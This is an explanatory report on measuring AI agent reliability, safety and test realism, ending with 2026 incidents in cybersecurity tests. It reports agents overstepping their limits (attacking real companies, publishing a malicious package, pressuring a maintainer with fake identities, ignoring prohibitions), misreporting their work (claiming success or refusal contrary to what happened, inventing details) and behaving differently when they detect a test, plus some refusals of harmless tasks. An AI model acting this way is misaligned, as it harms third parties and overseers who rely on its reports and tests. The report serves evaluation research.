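A success rate of 70% can mean that an agent always solves the same 70% of tasks, or that it solves every task 70% of the time. To tell these apart, researchers have to run each task more than once. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for k attempts:

chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

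chance that all succeed (pass^k) = pᵏ

With p = 0.7 and k = 4, the chance of at least one success is 0.99 and the chance of four out of four is 0.24. The chance of at least one success is a useful score when a good test can pick out the right attempt, as with some coding problems. A customer who wants a refund gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues proposed scoring such tasks by the chance that all k attempts succeed.

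Agents with the same average success rate can have different all-k success. Suppose an agent solves one task every time (p = 1.0) and another 40% of the time. Its average is again 0.7, but its all-four success is (1.0⁴ + 0.4⁴)/2 = 0.51, more than twice as high as if it solved both tasks 70% of the time. All-k success therefore has to be calculated for each task and then averaged.

Raising the observed success rate of each task to the power k also gives too high a figure on average. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

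all-k success = (ways to choose k from c) / (ways to choose k from n)

For six successes in eight runs and k = 4, this is 15/70, or 21%, whereas 0.75⁴ would give 32%.

In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, all-eight success would have been just 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. *CAST* (2026) still measures how often an agent succeeds on every attempt, using τ-bench and an extension with more varied simulated customers. τ²-bench, described in *MUA-RL* (2025), adds technical-support tasks in which the customer can also operate the system.

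Scores are much lower when they require both consistency and rule-following. In the shop, GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%. For Mistral, the figures were 46% and 3%. On ST-WebAgentBench, the best agent scored 20% under policy when one success in three attempts was enough, and 5% when it had to succeed and comply in all three.

### Reliability as a separate measure

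All-k success still depends heavily on how capable the agent is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure reliability separately from capability, using twelve measures grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

For consistency of outcomes, they run each task five times and average this value over the tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

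Here p is the observed success rate on one task. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with success rates of 1.0 and 0.4 would score 0.52, and one with 0.7 on both tasks would score 0.16. An agent that fails every time scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. Using few runs per task also inflates the score. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

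The robustness score compares accuracy before and after a change, such as a tool failure, a new data format or a reworded instruction. For predictability, the agent states its confidence c after each run, and the main score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web browsing and files. Newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability was only moderately better on τ-bench and hardly better on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways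 to solve a task. The study used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold might give different results.

Faulty checkers distort these measures too. The main results cover only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, almost every model looked less predictable. A model that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

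### Steps, time and money

Two agents may solve the same tasks while one takes three times as many steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, combine success and speed in one number, the Efficiency–Quality Area. They place all N tasks in a row and add up the steps as the agent works through them. For each solved task i, uᵢ is the share of the total step budget that the agent has used by the time it finishes that task. The score is:

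EQA = (1/N) × sum of (1 − uᵢ) over the solved tasks

Suppose an agent has two tasks with a limit of ten steps each, for a total budget of 20 steps. It solves the first in two steps and fails the second after ten. Then u₁ = 2/20 = 0.1 and EQA = 0.9/2 = 0.45. If the failed task comes first, the agent has used 12 of the 20 steps by the time it solves the other, and EQA falls to 0.4/2 = 0.20. As defined, the score depends on the order of the tasks, so comparisons are fair only if every agent gets the same order.

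On tasks within a single application, with up to 50 steps each, GPT-4o combined with the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest success rate, at 26.60%. UI-TARS-72B-DPO succeeded on 25.33% but had the highest efficiency score, 19.58% against 18.69% for the GPT-4o combination. The results show that the most efficient agent need not be the most successful, though the models are old and both gaps are small enough that the reversal could be due to chance.

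Agents can waste time as well as steps. In the τ-bench shop tasks, GPT-5 made the fewest redundant or irrelevant calls but took about 124 seconds per task, compared with 29 for Kimi and Mistral. Some developers report time next to the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes, with times based on simulated latency. Astra is better on both measures, so they don't need to be combined into one score to compare the two models.

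For a buyer, failed attempts cost money as well:

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / success rate

On the Vals AI leaderboard, for example, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per SWE-bench Verified task and solved 97%, which makes $1.33 per solved task. The measure favours cheap agents that usually fail, because it treats a failure as costing no more than the computing time. In practice, somebody has to find the failure and clean up after it. If each failure costs an amount L, the formula becomes:

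full cost per solved task = (average cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × L) / success rate

Three invented agents show how much this matters:

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per solved task | Full cost with L = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $0.10 | 10% | $1.00 | $46.00 |
| Agent B | $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| Agent C | $3.00 | 75% | $4.00 | $5.67 |

The agent with the lowest cost per solved task becomes by far the most expensive. The ranking depends on L, which differs between workplaces, so a benchmark cannot provide it.

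### What the agent tells the user

A run can end in the right state and still leave the user misinformed. τ-bench guards against this by checking the agent's messages for required information. In one task, the customer wants to know how much money two options would save, and the messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The check doesn't detect invented information, so a message with both correct sums and a made-up delivery date would pass.

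Cao and colleagues look for invented information. In the airline tasks, Mistral reported data correctly throughout in 45% of its runs. In the others, it made up details such as prices, confirmation numbers and flight information. GPT-5 made up details in 1% of its runs, but after a customer had confirmed a change, it sometimes said it would make the change and never made the function call. The customer would leave believing the change had been made.

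Omissions are harder to score than false statements. Suppose a coding agent for the invented shop cannot find the settings file it needs to test its repair, skips the test and reports that the discount bug is fixed. The report may be true, and the patch may pass the hidden tests, but the developer would want to know that the agent never tested it. To catch the omission, a checker has to know which obstacle the agent met and then check whether the final report mentions it.

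Such omissions need a separate score. If a new model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor but failed to mention obstacles more often, a combined score could stay the same.

### One combined score or several separate ones?

A single score makes agents easy to rank and gives developers a target for training. It is usually a weighted average, which lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. For example, if the success rate has a weight of 70% and the share of runs without damage has a weight of 30%, an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs and never does damage scores 0.86. An agent that succeeds in 85% of runs but deletes a customer database in 1% of them scores 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.89. The second agent ranks higher, although few companies would choose it.

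*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so an average is a poor measure of the worst cases. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall score, which averages only consistency, robustness and predictability.

Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem, however:

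safety = 1 − share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations

Low-, medium- and high-severity violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of runs. The team also publishes a breakdown by severity, which is the only way to distinguish the two.

Multiplying the conditions, as in completion under policy and gated success, prevents an agent from making up for a violation with better results elsewhere, but it also makes every violation count the same. Cao and colleagues name this as a limitation of their score and suggest weighting violations by risk, which would bring back the argument over weights. The product also gives zero both to an agent that fails harmlessly and to one that finishes the job but wrecks something else, although these outcomes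 are very different for the owner of the shop.

A benchmark that reported only harm would give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. On ST-WebAgentBench, WebVoyager's score fell only from 12.8% to 10.3% when violations counted, while another agent's fell from 26% to 15%. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager lost less because it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply, not because it was more careful. LPS-Bench has a similar weakness in its cases with manipulative users. Refusing counts as safe in those cases, so an agent that refused every request would score 100% on them.

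Separate scores avoid these problems but are hard to use. With twelve measures and 15 models, one model will rarely be best at everything, and readers may pick whichever measure suits them. The choice of categories also affects any average. LPS-Bench's average for well-meaning users includes a category for inefficient planning, which mostly measures wasted time and money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a safe rate of 95.52% in that category and averages 58.55% over all four categories. Without the inefficient planning category, its average is 46.2%.

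The most defensible compromise is for a company to set limits on the violations it will accept, exclude the agents that exceed them, and rank the rest on success and full cost. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum thresholds of this sort before an agent goes into service, with stricter ones for agents that work without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unsafe as a replacement for that person.

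Showing that an agent rarely causes disasters takes far more runs than most benchmarks provide. If an agent completed all 45 OSGuard tasks without a violation, its true violation rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 runs without a violation.

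## Comparisons of simulated tests with real conditions

Most of the tests described so far take place in simulated environments. An agent that cancels the wrong order in a simulated shop harms no customer, and researchers can easily reset the shop and rerun the task. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes the main weakness of simulation, the sim-to-real gap. Designers simplify the conditions they simulate, so a simulation often lacks the noise, variety and rare events of real use.

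Agent tests may simulate a tool, a website or a user. The model may also notice that the whole situation is staged.

### Imitated tools

ToolEmu, an early system by Ruan and colleagues (2024), used a language model to imitate tools, so nobody had to build them. When the agent tried to send an email or transfer money, the language model wrote the response that a real tool might give. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolEmu's findings that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases and that people judged 68.8% of the detected failures realistic.

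The 68.8% is a precision, the share of the failures found by ToolEmu that are realistic, and doesn't measure how many failures would occur with real tools but never appeared in the simulation. Suppose ToolEmu finds 100 failures, 69 of them realistic. If real tools would lead to 80 failures on the same tasks, ToolEmu found most of them, but if they would lead to 300, it missed more than three quarters. Simulated tools can hide failures when they have safeguards that the real tools lack. For example, a real shop may cancel an order at the first click, while the simulated shop asks for confirmation, which gives the agent a chance to notice its mistake.

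Some safety tests give the model no tools and grade only what it writes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) checked whether safe answers predict safe actions. Two models received the same prompts and rules, with and without a working tool for transferring money. The simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. In some runs it blocked forbidden transfers, and in others it recorded them but let them through.

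One prompt requested a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With tools, it made two $1,000 transfers at the permissive bank and tried to send the full $2,000 at the strict bank, which blocked the transfer.

The share of runs in which the models attempted or completed a forbidden transfer depended on how the request was framed:

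| Type of request | Llama 3.1 with tools | Mistral 7B with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as an "internal adjustment" | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Yu and colleagues describe both models as perfectly compliant in text, but in their results Mistral gave forbidden advice in 18% of the arithmetic cases, 18% of the emergencies and 2% of the authority cases. Tools did not change Mistral's rate in emergencies. Most of the increases with tools are far too large to be due to chance. However, both models are old, and the study compares two different measures, forbidden advice and forbidden tool calls.

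On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs at the strict bank but completed one in 41% of runs at the permissive bank. These are separate sets of runs, so the ratio between them means little. But a test that counts only completed harm will overrate the safety of an agent whose harmful attempts the sandbox blocks.

### Dangerous commands on a real operating system

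The bank in that experiment was simulated. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) installed the agent program OpenClaw on a real Ubuntu system and gave it 117 dangerous instructions, such as sending a login token to an unknown mailbox, restoring the system after each one. One AI judge read the agent's final reply, and another examined the results of commands that inspected the machine.

Agents based on six models carried out between 40.64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 71.51% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the instructions. In 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, the agent replied with a refusal even though the operation had gone through. In another 4.6% to 6.0%, it reported success although nothing had changed.

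Zhang and colleagues' totals don't support their conclusion that tests based only on replies make agents look safer than they are. Judging by its replies, Claude carried out 42.4% of the instructions, slightly more than it really did. For the other five models, the rate based on replies was equal to the real one or up to about three points higher. Replies are misleading in 8% to 10% of individual cases, but those that wrongly indicate an instruction was carried out and those that wrongly indicate it wasn't roughly cancel out in the totals.

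Some of those mismatches may be grading errors, since a mistake by either judge can create a false mismatch. When people reviewed 351 cases, they disagreed with the judge of replies on 4.0% and with the judge of the machine on 2.0%.

LITMUS has no control condition with simulated tools, so it can't show whether agents are more careful on a real machine. Its rates also apply only to instructions chosen for being dangerous. Some of these could be legitimate, since an administrator may have good reason to stop a remote-login service.

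The choice of test can also change which model looks safest. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed (Kendall's W = 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). But the benchmarks cover different risks, so differences in realism may not explain the disagreement.

### Copied and live websites

In 2025, Xue and colleagues tested six web agents on 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Four of the agents each completed about 30% of the tasks, and the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3%. Developers had reported scores of almost 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark.

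The lower scores on the new benchmark show that the earlier scores on WebVoyager were inflated. WebVoyager's tasks were easier and its AI judge was more lenient. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the lower scores don't measure how much worse agents do when they move from a simulated website to a live one.

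Live websites also make a benchmark hard to maintain. The team checked 650 older tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. It also left out websites with strong bot protection, which real users' agents encounter. Scores on the new benchmark also depend on the scaffold. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best result across two open scaffolds was 42.3%, well below Operator's.

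Testing purchases and bookings on live websites is harder because a successful run would place a real order. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 such tasks across 144 live websites. A person first completed each task and identified the web request that would make it final, such as the one that submits an order. The agent works on the real website until it sends this request, which a browser extension records and blocks before it reaches the site.

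On live websites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 reached 6.5%. Both do much better on OSWorld and WebArena, whose environments are simulated. Some live websites blocked the agents as bots or asked them to verify that they were human, which rarely happens in simulated environments. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of live websites alone, because agents also refused harmless tasks or stopped just before the final step, and the tasks differ from those in the older benchmarks. Each run also started with a fresh browser profile, and websites might block or challenge a user's own browser less often because it has a history and saved logins.

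Another problem with GPT-5.4's result is that the AI judge and a human reviewer did not agree on a single success. Of its 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewer passed 13. Their verdicts matched on 130 runs (84.97%), and the 23 disagreements equal the 10 and 13 passes combined, so they passed none of the same runs. By the same calculation, they agreed on 47 successes for Claude.

Even ClawBench simulates the last step, so nobody finds out whether the website would have accepted the order. It also excludes tasks that require a code sent to a phone, an identity check or several irreversible steps.

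Copies of websites let researchers control what changes between runs. *StressWeb* (2026) explains that fixed copies remove random variation, which makes an agent's errors easier to trace. *TimeWarp* (2026) uses several versions of the same website to test how agents cope with a redesign, which would take years to study on live websites. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its generated websites because older copies left them out. Live websites may still have difficulties that the designers of a copy did not anticipate.

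A direct comparison would give the same agent the same tasks on a copy of a website and on the live original. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) comes close to this by running four versions of a web agent on 150 tasks, both in a web simulated by a language model and in a real browser, although the browser displayed test pages rather than live websites. Success in the browser rose by 20 to 27 percentage points from the first version to the last, depending on the type of task, so at least some of what an agent learns in a simulated web carries over to a real browser. An AI judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser runs that failed a strict check, but it ranked the four versions in the same order as that check.

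### Simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who replaced τ-bench's simulated customer across all 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%.

The simulators made the agent's job easier. A person who wants to return something may give only a first name, while a simulator often supplies a full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent never has to ask. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those simulated by GPT-4o. People were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and used more accusing language. *UserProxyBench* (2026) also describes a simulated user who gives a phone number too early, and finds that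 the simulators' most common failure barely affects the agent's score.

A lower agent score doesn't make a simulator realistic either. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for their role. When they prompted a simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

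An average can hide errors that go in opposite directions, so both this study and Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, group tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of the data × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes in five runs with simulated users, from zero to five, so the average success rate in those runs was 50%. The average with people in the United States was close to that, at 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those with a 60% success rate in simulation.

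Part of this pattern may come from how the team chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task in 20% of simulated runs has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). Agents probably failed some of the "hardest" tasks in simulation by bad luck, and would have done better on them in a second set of simulated runs too.

Replacing one simulator with another is a simpler check. One agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point difference between two agents could therefore disappear if their developers used different simulated customers.

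A single simulated customer also can't show which people an agent serves badly. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke AAVE. The calibration error was also larger for AAVE speakers (20.3 points compared with 11.7).

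Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They were thus about as likely to consider a run successful whether it failed or passed the check. Neither judgment is fully reliable, because some of τ-bench's tasks are faulty and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record in the database.

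The participants in both studies were also stand-ins, playing a role with no money at stake. Both studies cover customer service, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to coding or web tasks. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### When the model recognises a test

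Even with perfect copies of the tools, websites and users, a model may recognise that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* says this can distort results because the model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or may behave more safely than it would in real use.

Suppose a model recognises a share q of its test runs as tests. It causes harm at rate v in those runs and at rate u in the others. The test then measures:

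observed harm rate = q × v + (1 − q) × u

If the model recognises 75% of the test runs as tests (q = 0.75), never does harm in those (v = 0) and does harm in 4% of the others (u = 0.04), the measured rate of harm is 1%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the rate there is 4%. But if it suspects one just as often in real use as in the test, the 1% is accurate. The error therefore depends on the difference in how often the model suspects a test during testing and in real use.

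Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured in two ways whether models recognise that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and wrote the tool responses. For unprompted awareness, an AI judge searched the transcripts for any mention of a test, and people reviewed what it found. For prompted awareness, the team showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or asked it after a run whether that run had been a test.

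Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These models date from 2025, so the rates are no longer current. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team couldn't read its reasoning, so its 0% is not comparable with the other two rates.

The rates also depend on how a run's branches are counted. A run can have several branches because the model that runs the test can go back and try a different approach if the tested model becomes suspicious. If the tested model mentions a test in one of three branches, but not in the last, the run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if any branch counts, and 1/3 if the branches are averaged. The rates above use the average.

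A model that mentions it may be in a test doesn't necessarily believe it is. Souly and colleagues found that models often raise the possibility and then carry on as if the situation were real. Anthropic notes about its own audits that the lack of a mention is also weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Claude Mythos acted as if it knew about a test but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning.

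Prompted tests help to show which features reveal a simulation. The AISI team took records of its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and recreated them in simulation. When models had to tell the real transcripts from the recreated ones, most did worse than chance and the best reached 62%, so the simulated user and tools were evidently quite convincing. But the same models could easily identify the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that these involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes situations.

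Better copies can't solve that problem, because the task itself raises suspicion. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion need not invalidate a test, since a model might be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. This is hard to check for tasks that models are not yet given in practice.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Because the researchers changed the awareness directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behaviour. The effect may vary between models. In LITMUS, telling the agent that a dangerous instruction was part of a security exercise made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse more often but made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly more willing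 to comply. Attackers also claim that their instructions are part of an exercise, so Claude may have refused because it suspected a trick, not because it thought it was being tested.

UK AISI's later paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, has the same limitation. It tests four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, in 297 scenarios. None of them sabotaged the research of its own accord, but all four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

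### How much a clean record proves

A harmful action may also be so rare that it never occurs in a test. If an agent causes harm in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is why a bound of 1% takes about 300 clean runs. At a 1% rate of harm, a company with 10,000 runs a day would still have about 100 harmful ones. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs causes harm, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

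By this rule, the upper bound on each model's sabotage rate would be about 1% if AISI's 297 scenarios were independent runs. But the scenarios reuse the same few research goals and methods, so they are not fully independent. Repeating tasks causes the same problem. If a team runs 30 tasks ten times each and the agent always behaves the same way on each task, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent observations, and the bound is almost 10%.

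The formula also assumes that the checker detects every harmful run. If it detects only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if a judge detects half of the harmful runs and flags none in 300 runs, the upper bound on the harm rate is 2%.

UK AISI's second test starts after an earlier model has begun to sabotage the work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. This starting point makes rare behaviour easier to observe, but AISI would have to know how often such situations arise in real use to turn the 7% into a real-world rate.

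More runs narrow the bound on the harm rate only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose 5% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out, perhaps because the simulated customers were never angry or vague. After 300 runs without harm, the harm rate on the other 95% could be up to 1%, but the rate on the untested 5% is unknown. If all the untested requests ended in harm, the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or almost 6%. After 30,000 runs of the same test without harm, the worst case would still be about 5%.

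## Test runs that reached real people and systems

In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests reached the real internet and acted against people and companies outside the tests. Investigators could then compare what a model had done to real systems with what it did in simulated versions of the same situation.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data called the flag.

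### Online by mistake and online by design

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in exercises from one outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
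- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target online and broke into a third party's system, but stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
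- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, but the exit command didn't work, and it also entered a third party's machine.

These incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so four in 481 million isn't a meaningful rate.

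AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those ten runs.

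| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its runs (21%), but these runs are not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. None of the other five models did so, but this is also weak evidence because each had only about nine runs. Even if all 44 of their runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

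According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that it had its own security incident, in which agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

The tests at Anthropic and AISI were very different from ordinary use. The testers had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and told the models to attack something. Anthropic later found that its standard cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. The incidents show that models can behave this way on real systems, but not how often they do so under other conditions.

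### Restarting a run with one change

The record of a single run rarely shows why the model acted as it did. To find out, investigators cut the record at a chosen point, change one piece of evidence in it and let the model continue from there. Another model writes the tool responses, so nothing reaches the real internet. The investigators repeat this many times, and a judge model counts how often the model takes the action in question. If h₀ is the share of restarts with that action when the record is unchanged, and h₁ is the share after the edit, then:

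effect of the evidence = h₁ − h₀

Everything before the cut is otherwise the same, so the difference comes from the edit or from chance.

Anthropic used this method to ask what would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the real company:

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Engaged the real target in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
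| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is forbidden | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An explicit instruction that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 restarts per condition. If that is the number, the first two rows differ by a single restart. An experiment of that size could miss an effect of up to about 20 points, and zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. But the drop from 69% to 23% is much too large to be chance.

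The registration record gave the model little new information, because it had already recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic interrupted the run at various points to ask, 89% of the model's answers described the company as real, and 75% also stated that the model was authorised to access the system. When asked who had given that permission, it answered every time that nobody had. A more realistic website would therefore probably not have made Opus 4.7 more careful, but a clear statement about permission did.

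Restarts can also show whether a good outcome was typical. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment and followed it for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions are closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

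The method is biased because a restarted model inherits the record of everything it did before the cut. Some of the harm after a restart may therefore continue what that record had already begun. The edits and simulated tool responses also only approximate what the model would have encountered.

### Why Anthropic revised its first account

In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be why they had attacked real targets. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

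Several experiments with Mythos 5 led to the change. Anthropic showed each tool response from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement to that effect. The model was evidently able to recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

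Anthropic then restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With added signs of the real internet, the model said that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts with or without those signs. If the model had acted this way because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less common.

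A blunt statement in the latest tool response that the host was on the public internet worked better. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the task's scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing in the record, 55% when it had taken one more turn since, and 40% after three more turns. An instruction at the start of a run with hundreds of steps may therefore have little effect by the end.

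Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 "really" believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints of unexpressed doubts.

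### AISI's replays of the attack on a maintainer

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the most serious run from AISI's test. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the full record of its run with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns and, in separate restarts, asked it about the situation.

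Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope with about four of these statements, but with all 16 it still continued preparing or carrying out the attack in every restart. The team then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it did so anyway in 3 of 25 restarts.

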